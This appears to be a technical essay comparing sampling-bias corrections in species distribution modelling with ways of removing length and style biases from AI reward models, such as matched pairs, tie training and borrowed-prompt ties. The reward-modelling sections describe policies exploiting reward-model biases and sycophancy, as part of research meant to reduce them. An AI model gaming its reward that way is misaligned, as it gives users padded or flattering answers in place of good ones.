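The solution has the form $v(t)\,e^{h(x_t)}$, up to a constant, where $h$ is a weighted sum of environmental variables and their transformations. Dividing by $v$ leaves $e^{h(x_t)}$, the estimate of the species' distribution. The trained policy in reinforcement learning has the same form, with the starting model in place of the visits and $r/\beta$ in place of $h$. (This parallel is an inference from the two formulas.)

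FactorBiasOut can use a large sample of visited sites in place of the full distribution of visits, and using that sample as Maxent's background gives the same answer in the limit. But if no function of the form $e^{h}$ fits the species' true distribution exactly, the best approximation can still depend on where observers went. Fan and colleagues raised the same reservation about inflexible classifiers.

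### Ridges and valleys

In a simple example, half of a region is ridge and half is valley, and a species is equally common in both. Observers visit the ridges nine times as often as the valleys, so 90 of every 100 sightings come from ridges. To estimate how good each habitat is for the species, the model in effect divides the habitat's share of the sightings by its share of the background.

| Background | Ridge share | Valley share | How much better ridges look |
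|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 9 times |
| Target group with no preference | 90% | 10% | equal (correct) |
| Target group three times as common in valleys | 75% | 25% | 3 times |

In the last row, ridges get nine times as many visits as valleys but have a third as many individuals from the target group, so 75% of the group's records come from ridges and 25% from valleys. Dividing the species' share of records by the group's gives 1.2 for ridges (90/75) and 0.4 for valleys (10/25). Ridges look three times as good as valleys because the method estimates the species' distribution relative to the group's, and the group prefers valleys.

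That error would be the same whether observers visited ridges ninety times as often as valleys or equally often. If they visited both equally often, a uniform background would give the right answer and a target-group background would introduce a threefold error. In an example like this one, the correction therefore reduces error when effort varies more than the group's abundance, and increases it when effort varies less.

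The arithmetic assumes that every record in the group becomes a background point. In the original method, each site with at least one record counts once, however many records it has. If observers visited every site in the region but went to each ridge site nine times as often, each site would still enter the background once and the correction would have no effect.

### Estimating a species relative to its group

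Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, work out the general case using the thinned Poisson process. Let $f(x)$ be the density of the species in environment $x$, $a(x)$ the summed density of the group, and $b(x)$ the average sampling effort there. Sightings of the species are proportional to $f(x)\,b(x)$ and records of the group to $a(x)\,b(x)$. With a uniform background, the estimate approaches $f(x)\,b(x)$ as the data grow. With the group's records as background, it approaches

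$$\frac{f(x)\,b(x)}{a(x)\,b(x)} = \frac{f(x)}{a(x)}.$$

Sampling effort cancels completely, and the estimate is unbiased if the group's summed density is the same in every environment. Individual species may have strong environmental preferences as long as these balance out across the group.

To illustrate the result, Botella and colleagues simulated species whose density followed a bell curve along a single environmental gradient from −5 to 5. They varied the curve's centre and width, the pattern of sampling effort, and how tightly the target group concentrated around the middle of the gradient. They drew 20,000 points for each estimate to make chance errors negligible. When the group was spread almost evenly, the method recovered the true curve even if observers had covered only half the gradient's sampled range or had crowded around one part of it.

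A concentrated group shifts the estimate away from the environments where the group is common. Take a generalist species centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a group centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing the species' curve by the group's puts the species' apparent centre at −2.3 and its apparent standard deviation at 2.3. A specialist with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.6 changes little, with an apparent centre of −1.1 and an apparent standard deviation of 0.63. If the group's standard deviation shrinks to 1, the generalist's ratio becomes lowest near the middle of the gradient and highest at the edge.

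The method works worst for species that live at the margins of the group's range, and Botella and colleagues advise against using it for them. For other species, they recommend a group that is jointly abundant across the widest range of environments and includes generalist species where possible. They also suggest including the species of interest, which limits the error because the group's density then can't fall to zero where that species still lives.

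These recommendations are hard to check from sightings alone. The group's records reflect the product $a(x)\,b(x)$, so separating the group's preferences from the observers' is the original problem, but for the whole group instead of one species. The method's advantage is that assuming many species' preferences roughly cancel may be easier to defend than an assumption about a single species.

### The test on 226 species

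Phillips and colleagues tested the method on 226 species in six regions: the Australian wet tropics, Ontario, New South Wales, New Zealand, South America and Switzerland. They fitted each model twice, once with 10,000 random background points and once with the sites where people had recorded any species in the target group. They scored the predicted maps against independent surveys that recorded both presences and absences, at 102 to 19,120 sites. Independent surveys matter because testing on sightings with the same bias as the training data can reverse which background appears better.

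The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random site where the species is present above a random site where it is absent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Maxent's average AUC rose from 0.7276 to 0.7569. The three other methods, including boosted regression trees, gained between 0.027 and 0.038. These average gains are modest, but changing the background mattered slightly more than switching modelling methods.

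The gain was larger where sampling was more biased. Phillips and colleagues measured bias by how easily a model could tell the target group's sites from random ones, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Ontario was the most biased at 0.95, and the plants of New South Wales were the least at 0.71. Across the ten target groups, the rank correlation between this measure and Maxent's gain was 0.87. The measure is imperfect because a group that lives in only part of a region will look biased even if it was sampled evenly.

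*Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* (Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to test DeepMaxent, a neural network that learns all the species in a group together. Comparing its results by region with earlier ones for Maxent shows where the average gain comes from.

| Region | Maxent, random background | Maxent, target group | DeepMaxent, random background | DeepMaxent, target group |
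|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian wet tropics | 0.686 | 0.732 | 0.654 | 0.714 |
| Ontario | 0.587 | 0.716 | 0.593 | 0.732 |
| New South Wales | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.718 | 0.752 |
| New Zealand | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.744 | 0.754 |
| South America | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Switzerland | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.810 | 0.850 |
| Average of regions | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.767 |

The Maxent columns come from different studies with somewhat different settings, so small differences between them mean little. Ontario gained the most by far. South America showed a slight fall, which Phillips and colleagues found was not statistically significant. Switzerland's gain is surprising because its records are extensive and of high quality. But they come only from forested areas, so random background points included much land that could support forest but currently doesn't.

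The biggest improvement was for the Golden-crowned Kinglet, a bird that lives across most of Ontario and favours old conifer stands. With a random background, Maxent's AUC for the kinglet was 0.34, so it ranked a place without the bird above a place with it about two times in three. The map looked much like a map of observers, who concentrate in the south. With target-group background, the AUC was 0.84. The new predicted range covered most of the province and left out mainly the southernmost tip, the only part where most trees are deciduous. The model also strongly predicted kinglets in the far northeast, where there is little evidence that they breed.

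The average gain could also have come from the choice of test sites. Most of them lay in much the same kinds of places as the sightings, so a target-group background might help simply by concentrating the model on the conditions that the test covers. For the other three methods, the gain did correlate more strongly with the similarity between training and test sites than with the bias. For Maxent, it correlated more strongly with the bias (0.87) than with the similarity (0.81). Phillips and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias is enough to explain Maxent's gain, but with only ten target groups, the gap between the two correlations is weak evidence. They also considered whether target-group sites without a sighting of the species were acting as true absences. If so, removing the species' own sites from the background should have helped, but it made almost no difference.

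One result from Ryckewaert and colleagues suggests another way to cancel out sampling effort. They trained a version of their network to predict which species people had recorded at each site, given that they had recorded something. With no background correction, its average AUC was 0.731, the highest of any uncorrected model, and in Ontario it reached 0.661 while the others were below 0.61. It probably did better because effort at a site affects all its species in much the same way. But the network also discards information about how each species' numbers vary from site to site, and with target-group background its AUC reached only 0.745, below the other corrected models.

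### Hoverflies with known sampling effort

The true sampling effort is unknown in most real data, so a test can show that a correction improves the map but not whether it recovers the effort. British hoverfly records are an exception because the number of visits to every square kilometre between 1983 and 2002 is known. In *Target-group backgrounds prove effective at correcting sampling bias in Maxent models*, Barber, Ball and colleagues (2021) used these visit counts to build a reference map for each of 58 species, and compared the reference maps with maps that relied on other corrections. As a check, they also simulated 50 species with known distributions and sampled them with the real pattern of visits.

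Uncorrected maps showed good habitat clustered around London and other English cities and almost none in Scotland. Target-group background came closest to the reference maps, both in overall overlap and in the position of each species' range, and was the only correction whose maps looked similar to them by eye. Drawing the background in proportion to human population density, or to ease of travel from cities, improved the scores, but the change in the maps was often hard to see. Observers evidently choose their sites for reasons that population and travel time capture poorly, and the records of other hoverflies reflect those reasons, whatever they are.

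The method also overcompensated, adding more false range than any other correction, most visibly in the far north. Based on Botella and colleagues' formula, this may be because the method divides by the density of hoverflies as a group. Hoverflies are more abundant at lower latitudes, so the division inflates the estimates in northern Scotland. Barber and colleagues consider this error minor compared with the range that the other methods missed, and they recommend checking maps for biological realism.

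Hoverflies are also a favourable case because one recording scheme collected all the records. On a general wildlife app, people who photograph garden birds may never look for foxes. *Ghost in the Prairie*, a study of the swift fox, therefore limits its background to people who had reported at least one swift fox, using 10,000 of their sightings of vertebrates and their relatives. People may also differ in how readily they report what they find. Partly for this reason, *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* takes part of its background from reports of other ticks, on the expectation that the same sorts of people send them in.

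### Larger tests and unsampled regions

The newest test is far larger. Arens, van Tiel and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained neural networks on volunteers' records of 5,771 plant species from around the world and tested them on independent vegetation plots. The average AUC was 0.801 with random background points and 0.855 with target-group points. Redesigning the network added only about 0.003. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (2024) observes that modellers seldom combine the two kinds of background. Arens and colleagues tried the combination and got 0.845, slightly worse than the target group alone. Their plots are densest in Europe, Australia and the United States, so the averages are less informative about the tropics.

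Target-group background also depends on overlap, because it can cancel sampling effort only where there was some. A place with no records of any species contributes nothing to the background. Wightman, Eckert and colleagues (2025), in *Where Climate Change and Sampling Bias Collide*, tested this limit on about 700 land vertebrates in Canada, where records cover only 18% of the country's range of temperature and rainfall, compared with 62% in the United States. Target-group background clearly improved on no correction when judged against species lists from national parks and experts' range maps. Counting each visited square once worked about as well as weighting it by its number of records. Including the density of records in the model as a bias covariate (a measured variable that explains sampling effort and is held constant when predicting) did slightly better still.

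Yet the corrected maps disagreed widely. The uncorrected models predicted an average of 18 species per square, compared with 46 with target-group background and 127 with the bias covariate. The methods differed most in the barely sampled north. For the black bear, the target-group map faded out well short of the northern edge of the known range, while the covariate map extended beyond it. The covariate maps also showed species spread almost evenly from south to north, which Wightman and colleagues consider unrealistic, so the covariate's better scores aren't enough to decide which map to trust in the north.

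## Matching the comparison in preference data: same-prompt pairs, edited pairs and ties

In preference data, the rejected response plays the part that background points play in a species map, because a reward model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, a rater and an occasion, much as sightings and a target-group background share the observers' habits, so whatever these add equally to both scores drops out. (This correspondence is an inference from how the two methods work. None of the reward-modelling papers discussed here draws it.)

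Length and style differ between the two responses, so the comparison doesn't cancel their effects. Developers have tried to correct for this by matching the responses more closely, rewriting one of them, and adding pairs of equally good responses that the reward model should score the same.

### What a shared prompt cancels

Suppose that a response's appeal to raters is the sum of four parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + q(x,y) + w\,\ell(y) + k(x)\,\ell(y).$$

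Here $a(x)$ is the effect of the prompt alone, $q$ is the quality of the response, and $\ell$ is an incidental feature such as length. The raters' general taste for that feature is $w$, and $k(x)$ is the extra taste they have for it on prompts like $x$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, which is

$$q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) + \big(w + k(x)\big)\big(\ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)\big).$$

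Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes any effect of the prompt that affects both equally, however large it is. The preference for the feature remains, including the part that depends on the prompt.

Suppose users enjoy romantic role-play so much that every role-play reply gets two extra points, and flirtatious ones get three. When raters compare two role-play replies, the two points they share cancel. But a flirtatious reply still has a one-point lead over an equally good plain one, so it will win 73% of the time.

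Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, depends on this cancellation. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, write out the reward that a trained policy $\pi$ implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible to calculate. DPO doesn't need to calculate it because it is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference.

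The nearest ecological design is probably the version of DeepMaxent that predicted which species people had recorded at each site. It cancels sampling effort in a similar way but loses information about how a species' numbers vary from site to site, which is a serious loss for an ecologist. Losing information about how responses to different prompts compare matters less for a reward model, because a policy chooses its response but not its prompt.

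### Pairs matched on length

A developer who suspects that length is distorting the reward might keep only pairs of equal length. The model then can't learn from the data to favor length, but it doesn't learn to ignore length either.

To see why, take a reward with two parts, $w_q\,q + w_\ell\,\ell$, and write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$ for the chosen response's lead in quality and in length. Training adjusts $w_\ell$ in proportion to

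$$(1 - \sigma(m))\,\Delta \ell, \qquad m = w_q\,\Delta q + w_\ell\,\Delta \ell.$$

If every pair has $\Delta\ell = 0$, the adjustment is always zero and every value of $w_\ell$ fits the data equally well, so the weight stays where it started. A model that already favored long answers will go on favoring them, and the policy can exploit this because its own answers can vary in length. A penalty on large weights would shrink $w_\ell$, but the data would not affect how much. In ecological terms, this is a failure of overlap, like trying to learn whether a species avoids roads from a survey conducted entirely at one distance from the road.

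Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, made pairs of this kind by editing and trained reward models on them. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then wrote some versions that changed only the length, for instance by adding or deleting filler, and others that changed the content but kept the length, for instance by removing details. A reward model scored the originals and the versions with altered length. Kim and colleagues classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of these length changes reversed the model's preference, as they did for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).

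The training data came from these biased pairs. Where the model had favored a long response A over a shorter response B, A was cut to B's length and B was labelled as better. The model was also trained to prefer A to a degraded version of A that was just as long. This produced about 412,000 pairs in total, all roughly matched on length.

Kim and colleagues argue that repeated training on such pairs gradually weakens the influence of length. The algebra gives no reason to expect this from exact matching. (Their matching is looser, since they count two responses as equally long if they fall in the same fifth of the length distribution, and differences within a fifth could push the weight either way.)

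The main test uses pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, in which people preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model scored the shorter response higher on 24.9% of these pairs. After the whole network was retrained on the matched pairs, the figure rose to 49.3%. Retraining with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, gave 24.8%. One explanation that fits the algebra is that retraining the whole network overwrote the model's bias toward longer responses, while LoRA left it in place because nothing in the data counteracted it.

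Random guessing would score about 50% on this test, so the retrained model may have stopped using length without learning what else made the shorter responses better. On RewardBench, a general benchmark of choosing the better of two responses, both models scored close to chance, the retrained one at 50.6% and the original at 48.6%.

The results were better for the policies trained on these reward models. With the retrained model, the policy's answers were 45% shorter and won 37.2% of comparisons against a reference model after adjusting for length, compared with 19.0% for the original model. Brevity alone can't account for this, because a rival method, ODIN, produced even shorter answers and won only 12.2%. It isn't clear how a reward model that does no better than chance on RewardBench produced this gain.

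### Edits that change more than they should

The labels on Kim and colleagues' edited pairs are a separate weakness, because no person compared the shortened A with B. The reversal shows that the reward model's ranking depended on something the edit changed, which could have been padding or useful detail. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that each edit preserved what it was meant to. It rejected about 0.2% of the length edits and 1% of the content edits, so either nearly all the edits were sound or the check was lenient.

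*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids editing style because a paraphrase meant to change only the style may accidentally alter the quality, and its changes may not resemble the style differences in the answers the reward model later scores. Its method, Crome, edits quality instead. A language model lists what makes a good answer to the question, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an existing answer to be better or worse in one of these respects. Crome then trains the reward model to score the better version higher.

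This works without a list of the incidental features, but those features can still change along with the quality. An edit that makes an answer more thorough will usually make it longer, and a label favoring the edited answer then rewards both thoroughness and length. Crome counters this with a second set of pairs, each made of two answers placed under an unrelated prompt and labeled as equally good.

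Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma 2, an open 9-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.1% to 85.5%. They also tested a version of Crome that judges two answers together, using a benchmark that alters the wording or layout of its items without changing their meaning. This version beat RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Training on quality edits without any ties did worse than every variant that included ties.

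Part of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the editor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a weaker editor, Gemma 3, the version that judges answers together averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.8% with Gemini. Standard training averaged 80.6%, so the editor's knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

### How ties set a weight to zero

Kim and colleagues produced many pairs that do carry information about length, each made up of an answer and a shortened version with the same content. They used these pairs only to diagnose the bias and left ties out of training. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on such pairs.

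A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in an incidental feature. The developer picks the "winner" by a coin flip and adds the pair to the ordinary data, so the training procedure needs no change. Since $\Delta q = 0$, the predicted difference is $m = w_\ell\,\Delta\ell$, and the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big].$$

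This loss is smallest when $m = 0$, where it equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the model scores the longer response two points higher, the loss is 1.13. Because the two responses differ in length, $m$ can be zero only if $w_\ell$ is zero. Unlike matched pairs, ties therefore push $w_\ell$ toward zero, and they do not affect the weight for quality.

Ties have to compete with the ordinary comparisons, which may support a taste for length. Moya and colleagues work out where that taste comes from in a model that adds up weighted features. With one measure of quality and one incidental feature, and if predicted differences are small, their result reduces to

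$$w_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{S_{qq}\,\mu_\ell - S_{q\ell}\,\mu_q}{S_{qq}S_{\ell\ell} - S_{q\ell}^2}.$$

Here $\mu_q$ and $\mu_\ell$ are the chosen responses' average leads in quality and length, $S_{qq}$ and $S_{\ell\ell}$ are the average squares of those leads, and $S_{q\ell}$ is the average of their product. These averages are over the whole population of comparisons, so collecting more of the same data will not change the answer. In a simulation with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs where the incidental features pointed to the wrong response stayed near 25% however many comparisons were added. Making a quarter of the training pairs ties raised it to about 70%.

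Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight will generally not be zero. The formula gives zero when chosen responses are longer only to the extent that better responses are longer, or $\mu_\ell/\mu_q = S_{q\ell}/S_{qq}$. This happens if raters choose by quality alone, as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, and the model measures quality perfectly. So length gets a nonzero weight either because raters like length for its own sake or because the model measures quality imperfectly and length helps predict it. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied seemed to rely on length because quality was harder to measure, which suggests that the second reason is common.

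Ties can shift weight from length to quality. Let $\beta = 1$, $S_{qq} = S_{\ell\ell} = 1$, $S_{q\ell} = 0.5$ and $\mu_q = 0.2$. If $\mu_\ell$ is 0.1, length gets no weight. If it is 0.16, length gets a weight of 0.16 and quality a weight of 0.32. If, in this second case, a quarter of the training pairs are ties with an average squared difference in length of 3, the weight on length falls to 0.07 and the weight on quality rises to 0.37.

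Moya and colleagues regard this kind of rise as an improvement because it moves the weight on quality towards the value it would have if length were not in the model (0.40 in this example). That is right if length was only a proxy for quality. But if raters like length for its own sake, their true weight on quality was 0.32, and the rise is part of their preference for length being counted as preference for quality. A reward model trained on length ties might then overvalue whatever tends to accompany length, such as detail. This reservation follows from the same formula, but Moya and colleagues do not raise it.

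### Hotels and emojis

The main tests of tie training use invented hotels. In the first, Moya and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a small open language model, with DPO to choose the better of two hotels for a user. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, including the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not affect the right choice, but in the training data the better hotels also had newer buildings and bigger lobbies. To make each tie, they took two hotels of nearly equal merit and gave one the best value for all seven details and the other the worst. Ties made up 70% of the training pairs.

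*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with cleaner ties. Each tie paired two descriptions of the same hotel, with the seven details in the second copied from another hotel. The study added 2,000 of these ties to 5,000 ordinary comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in both studies.

| Test pairs | First study, no ties | First study, with ties | *Selective Tie Learning*, no ties | *Selective Tie Learning*, with all ties |
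|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better hotels look better, as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| Looks unrelated to merit | 74.0 | 82.9 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
| Better hotels look worse | 64.2 | 86.7 | 30.5 | 95.3 |

As Moya and colleagues point out in the second paper, a model can do well on the reversed pairs in the last row because it has learned to prefer shabby lobbies. A model that ignored the seven details would do equally well in every row. In *Selective Tie Learning*, where the same hotels appear in every test, the ties bring the three figures close together. In the first study, the model with ties did about four points better on the reversed pairs than on the unrelated ones. The ties may have slightly overcorrected, but the test sets may also have differed in difficulty.

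The second paper also asks which ties are worth adding. The adjustment that a tie makes to the weights on incidental features is proportional to

$$\tanh(m/2)\,d,$$

where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses and $d$ is their difference in those features. If the model already scores both the same, the tie changes nothing. This suggests a simple procedure. The developer trains a model on ordinary comparisons, has it score a pool of candidate ties, keeps the ties with the largest gaps and trains again from the beginning. Under some assumptions about how the ties are distributed, no other rule that relies on these gaps alone has a better expected result.

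With 500 ties selected by this rule from the pool of 2,000, accuracy on the reversed hotels was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. They ran a similar test on real answers to risky questions, where the safe answer was always right. They inserted small blue diamonds into the answers, usually more into the safe one, and made each tie by pairing a safe answer with a copy of itself without diamonds. With the diamonds reversed, accuracy was 68.4% for selected ties and 59.3% for random ones.

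The correction worked less well for emojis than for hotels. Even with all 2,000 ties, accuracy was 84.0% when the diamonds were uninformative and 75.5% when they were reversed, so the model's scores still depended on them. The correction also lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training, from 96.1% to 92.6%.

Retraining from the beginning mattered. Continuing to train the biased hotel model with all 2,000 ties instead brought its accuracy on the reversed pairs to only 80.2%. The mean squared gap between its scores for the two sides of a held-out tie rose from 27.4 before the correction to 32.8, whereas retraining from the beginning reduced it to 0.5. Continued training had improved accuracy without making the model less sensitive to the irrelevant details, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

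All these experiments are artificial by design, because the researchers could measure the effect only if they knew which details were irrelevant. Neither paper tests tie training on natural preference data with naturally occurring biases.

### Where the ties come from

Training on a tie corrects only the features in which its two responses differ, so ties that vary only in length don't correct how the model scores bullet points. Ties also need to vary the features separately. If every tie pairs a long plain answer with a short, heavily formatted one, the model can score the two equally by using weights on length and formatting that cancel each other out.

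Moya and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know what the incidental feature is can list plausible candidates, such as wordiness, style and formatting, and make ties for each. But this misses features that nobody thinks to list, and nobody would have listed goblins before OpenAI's audit found them.

A second difficulty is that someone has to decide that the two responses are equally good. It is tempting to ask raters, but a rater's "tie" doesn't mean quite that. Liu and colleagues use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula from 1967 in which raters call a tie when they see little difference. With a parameter $t \geq 1$ for how readily they do so, and $\Delta$ for the true difference in score, the probability of a tie is

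$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(t^2 - 1)\,e^{\Delta}}{(e^{\Delta} + t)(t\,e^{\Delta} + 1)}.$$

If $t = 2$, raters call a tie 33% of the time when two responses are truly equal and 27% of the time when one is a full point better, so many of the responses they tie are only approximately equal.

In simulations by Moya and colleagues, approximate ties, whose responses differed slightly in quality and greatly in incidental features, worked nearly as well as exact ones. But the simulations drew the two differences independently, and ties that come from raters will break that assumption if the raters have the bias that the ties are meant to correct. For example, if raters count 200 extra words as worth one point of quality, they will call two answers tied when one is 200 words longer and a point worse. A reward model trained on such ties will learn that 200 words make up for a point of quality, so it will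 reproduce the bias in full.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* conclude that ties can't correct for anything that fools careful raters. If those raters can tell only whether an answer looks good after close inspection, ties between answers that pass will reduce only the weight on what looks good at a glance.

Developers can make ties by editing responses, without using raters, but they must then judge for themselves which features shouldn't affect the reward. Padding an answer, for example, changes its length and keeps its content, but most readers prefer the answer without it. Labelling the two versions as equal trains the reward model to be indifferent to something people dislike. Target-group background is more cautious because it can preserve a plant's real tendency to grow along roadsides, whereas a tie trains the reward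 model to give the feature no weight.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Crome creates ties by taking two answers to one question, placing them under an unrelated question and labelling them equal because neither answers it. This requires no list of features or judgement about quality. It follows from the reward equation that a reward model that scored only length would give the same difference in reward between the two answers under both questions. The original label requires different rewards under the first question, while the tie requires equal rewards under the second, so a reward can satisfy both only if it depends on how well the answer fits the question.

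Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, and adding ties between answers paired with an unrelated prompt suppresses any part that depends only on the answer. These ties should work well against biases toward length, emojis and goblins. They should do little about sycophancy, because an answer can agree with a user's false belief only under the prompt that expresses it. They may also suppress some real virtues. Most people would still prefer a clear, courteous answer to a garbled, rude one under an unrelated prompt, but the two are labelled as equal.

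The evidence for these ties is encouraging but mixed. Of the kinds of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried, they gave the best average on RewardBench. On the benchmark with altered wording, the best results came from ties in which a language model rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected answer's style. RRM also uses ties between answers to other prompts. *Selective Tie Learning* does not test these, and notes that its theory doesn't cover them because the two answers differ in content as well as style.

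Of the comparison sets used by the methods here, these borrowed answers come closest to a literal target group, which would be a pool of responses that the same users or raters had rewarded for other purposes. To learn what people value in coding answers, for example, a developer would train a model to distinguish the coding answers people liked from the recipes, travel plans and homework help they liked. Anything that attracts likes in every kind of answer would appear in both sets and cancel out.

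None of the papers discussed here tests such a baseline. Crome's ties reuse answers from the same labelled data, but only to mark two of them as equal, not to compare what people liked for one purpose with what they liked for others.

Botella and colleagues' formula divides a species' density by its group's, which implies that the pooled baseline would estimate what people value in coding answers relative to what they value in other answers. Suppose that users are three times as likely to like a long answer as a short one on any subject, and that being correct makes a coding answer four times as likely to be liked and other answers twice as likely. If the answers shown are otherwise similar, the pooled baseline removes the effect of length, but it also halves the apparent value of being correct, from four to two.

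The preferences of many species may balance out across a target group, but people want correct and clear answers for nearly every purpose, so the baseline would remove much of what the reward model is supposed to learn. The baseline might still be useful for a quality that matters for one purpose and hardly for others, such as humor.

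## Measuring the bias and holding it constant: bias covariates and length control

Target-group background corrects for observers' habits without anyone having to identify them, but it measures a species only relative to its group. Other ecologists name the likely source of the bias, such as distance from a road, and estimate its effect on the records. They then draw the map as if that distance were the same everywhere. AI developers do much the same with length. They estimate how strongly a judge favors long answers, then compare answers as if they were equally long. The correction is sound only if the variable distorts the record and has no bearing on what the modeller wants to measure, but length often does have a bearing on how good an answer is.

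### Equal access everywhere

Warton, Renner and Ramp (2013), in *Model-Based Control of Observer Bias for the Analysis of Presence-Only Data*, object that target-group background "replaces observer bias with species richness bias". Botella and colleagues later worked out the general form of this weakness, which is that a species looks scarcer wherever its group is more abundant. The error could be large in the region near Sydney that Warton and colleagues studied, because the number of species there varied more than tenfold from place to place.

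Their own method changes the model and leaves the background points alone. It sorts the explanatory variables into two lists. Environmental variables $x$, such as temperature and rainfall, describe what the species needs. Bias covariates $z$, such as distance from a main road, describe how easily people reach a place. The model treats the logarithm of $\mu$, the expected number of sightings per square kilometre, as a sum:

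$$\log \mu(s) = f(x(s)) + g(z(s)).$$

To draw the map, the modeller replaces $z(s)$ with a single value $a$ at every location:

$$\log \hat\mu(s) = f(x(s)) + g(a).$$

In the thinned process, $f$ should capture the species' abundance and $g$ the sampling effort, up to a constant that sightings alone can't supply.

Suppose that sightings halve with every 5 km from a road, and that a valley 10 km from the road suits a tree species twice as well as a roadside wood. The model predicts half as many sightings in the valley as in the wood, because the distance cuts the valley's sightings to a quarter. If we set the distance to zero for both places, the model predicts twice as many sightings in the valley, which matches the difference in suitability. Setting both distances to 10 km instead would divide both predictions by four and leave the comparison unchanged.

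The choice of $a$ is harmless only because the two parts of the model add up without interacting. Warton and colleagues warn that if the effect of climate on the records depended on access, no method could recover a response to climate free of observer bias.

FactorBiasOut, the version of Maxent for biased records, also divides out the observers' effort, but the modeller has to supply the pattern of visits. With bias covariates, the modeller supplies only the variables that might explain the visits, and the model estimates each one's effect from the sightings. Warton and colleagues point out that the idea is old. Statisticians have used analysis of covariance to compare treatments at a common value of some other variable for more than eighty years.

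They illustrate the method with *Eucalyptus apiculata*, a tree that park rangers had mostly reported near main roads and near Sydney. Adding distance from main roads and from urban areas improved the model's fit, and predicted sightings fell with both distances. With both distances set to zero everywhere, the map showed more of the tree in remote areas, including Wollemi National Park, about 150 km north-west of Sydney.

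### The test on 62 species

Warton and colleagues then fitted models for 62 trees and shrubs of the myrtle family, including *E. apiculata*, and tested them on systematic surveys that recorded both presences and absences. Each model used four environmental variables (the number of fires since 1943, maximum and minimum temperature, and rainfall) and the two distances. To keep the test separate from the training data, they divided the region into squares 32 km wide and predicted each square using models fitted to other squares.

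Holding access constant gave better predictions than no correction for 52 of the 62 species, but the average gain in AUC was only 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 2.6%). The method did better than using the other 61 species as a target group for 40 species and worse for 22. But four species did about 10% better with the target group, which reduced the method's average advantage to 0.6%, within the margin of error.

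This is a fairly weak win, given that the region's uneven species richness should have put the target group at a disadvantage. Warton and colleagues also chose the strength of each model's complexity penalty by how well the model predicted the survey data, which probably makes all the methods look better than they are.

*E. apiculata* itself gained little, perhaps because it had few records. The model must estimate the effects of access and climate from the same sightings, so the method is least reliable for rare species. *Correcting for observer bias behaviour* objects that setting a covariate to one value assumes all observers behave alike, when a ranger with a vehicle and a weekend walker may respond very differently to the same distance from a road.

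The method's practical advantage is that it needs no target group. *Investigating the potential of social media and citizen science data* used distance to the nearest city, distance to the nearest road and population density instead, because collecting social media posts about comparable species would have taken too much time and computing.

### Records of other species as a covariate

Roads and cities may be poor guides to where naturalists go. In the British hoverfly study, correcting for population density or travel time barely changed the maps. Chauvier, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Novel methods to correct for observer and sampling bias*, looked for bias covariates closer to sampling effort. One they used was the density of target-group records around each place.

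They compared the options on 1,900 plant species in the European Alps, using both held-out blocks of the map and independent test data. They also tried resampling each species' records across environments before fitting the model. Combining resampling with a bias covariate gave the best results in every evaluation. The density of target-group records gave the most realistic maps, and the number of species predicted for each place correlated at about 0.5 with experts' estimates.

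This covariate is a hybrid of the two approaches, and it can inherit the target group's weakness. As before, let $f(x)$ be the density of the species, $a(x)$ the density of the group and $b(s)$ the sampling effort. The logarithm of the group's record density is $D(s) = \log a(x) + \log b(s)$. Sightings of the species then satisfy

$$\log f(x) + \log b(s) = \big[\log f(x) - \log a(x)\big] + D(s).$$

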